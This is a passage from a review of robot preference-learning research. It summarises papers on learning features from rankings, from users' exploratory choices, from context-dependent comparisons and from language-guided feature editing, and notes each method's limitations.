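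In a simulated task, a robot arm had to push objects to a goal area together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, the method succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly the same as a robot trained on the true reward. The alternatives, including a standard method that used the same rankings to predict the reward directly, didn't get much above 10%. With 25 rankings, the method still succeeded about 45% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that distances can encode preferences efficiently. But a program that knew the true reward produced all the rankings, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can express their preferences by comparing videos. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) also uses preference feedback to train a robot's visual embedding. It criticizes earlier methods, including similarity questions, for relying on hand-picked features or simple descriptions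 such as positions.

More recently, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, looked for an alternative to asking people what is alike, arguing that such questions take effort and distract users from customising their robot. They recorded which videos, sounds and head movements 25 people chose to try out while designing signals for a small robot that finds lost items. Their program treats two behaviours as alike if the person tried both or ignored both. In a test with 42 other people, the resulting features did better than ones learned without human data, and the robot needed fewer answers to learn what someone liked. But the assumption is crude, since a user might ignore one sound because it is too loud and another because it is too dull, and the program would still count this as evidence that the two are alike.

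*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) separates how much a feature matters from what a person wants overall. A robot's distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is off. The researchers show people two situations and ask where the robot better respects a given feature. When the stove is off, people can answer that both are equally good, so the robot learns to treat all distances from it as the same. In simulation, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, not counting the 100 questions each method first used to learn its features. In a user study, 12 people were able to teach the robot their differing views of when each feature mattered.

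*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets people explain in words what matters. If a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add "distance from the laptop" to the robot's list of features, widen it to cover all electronics, and remove features that seem irrelevant. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each feature counts, and in which direction. In simulated tests, a method that could only add features scored a perfect 1 when the correction required only a new feature, but 0.59 when it required widening an existing one. Widening a feature saves the user from mentioning every device, but the user never mentioned phones or calculators, or said that anything had stopped mattering. The language model infers both from what it has learned about people in general. If it removes a feature that this user cares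 about, the robot treats outcomes that differ only in that feature as the same.
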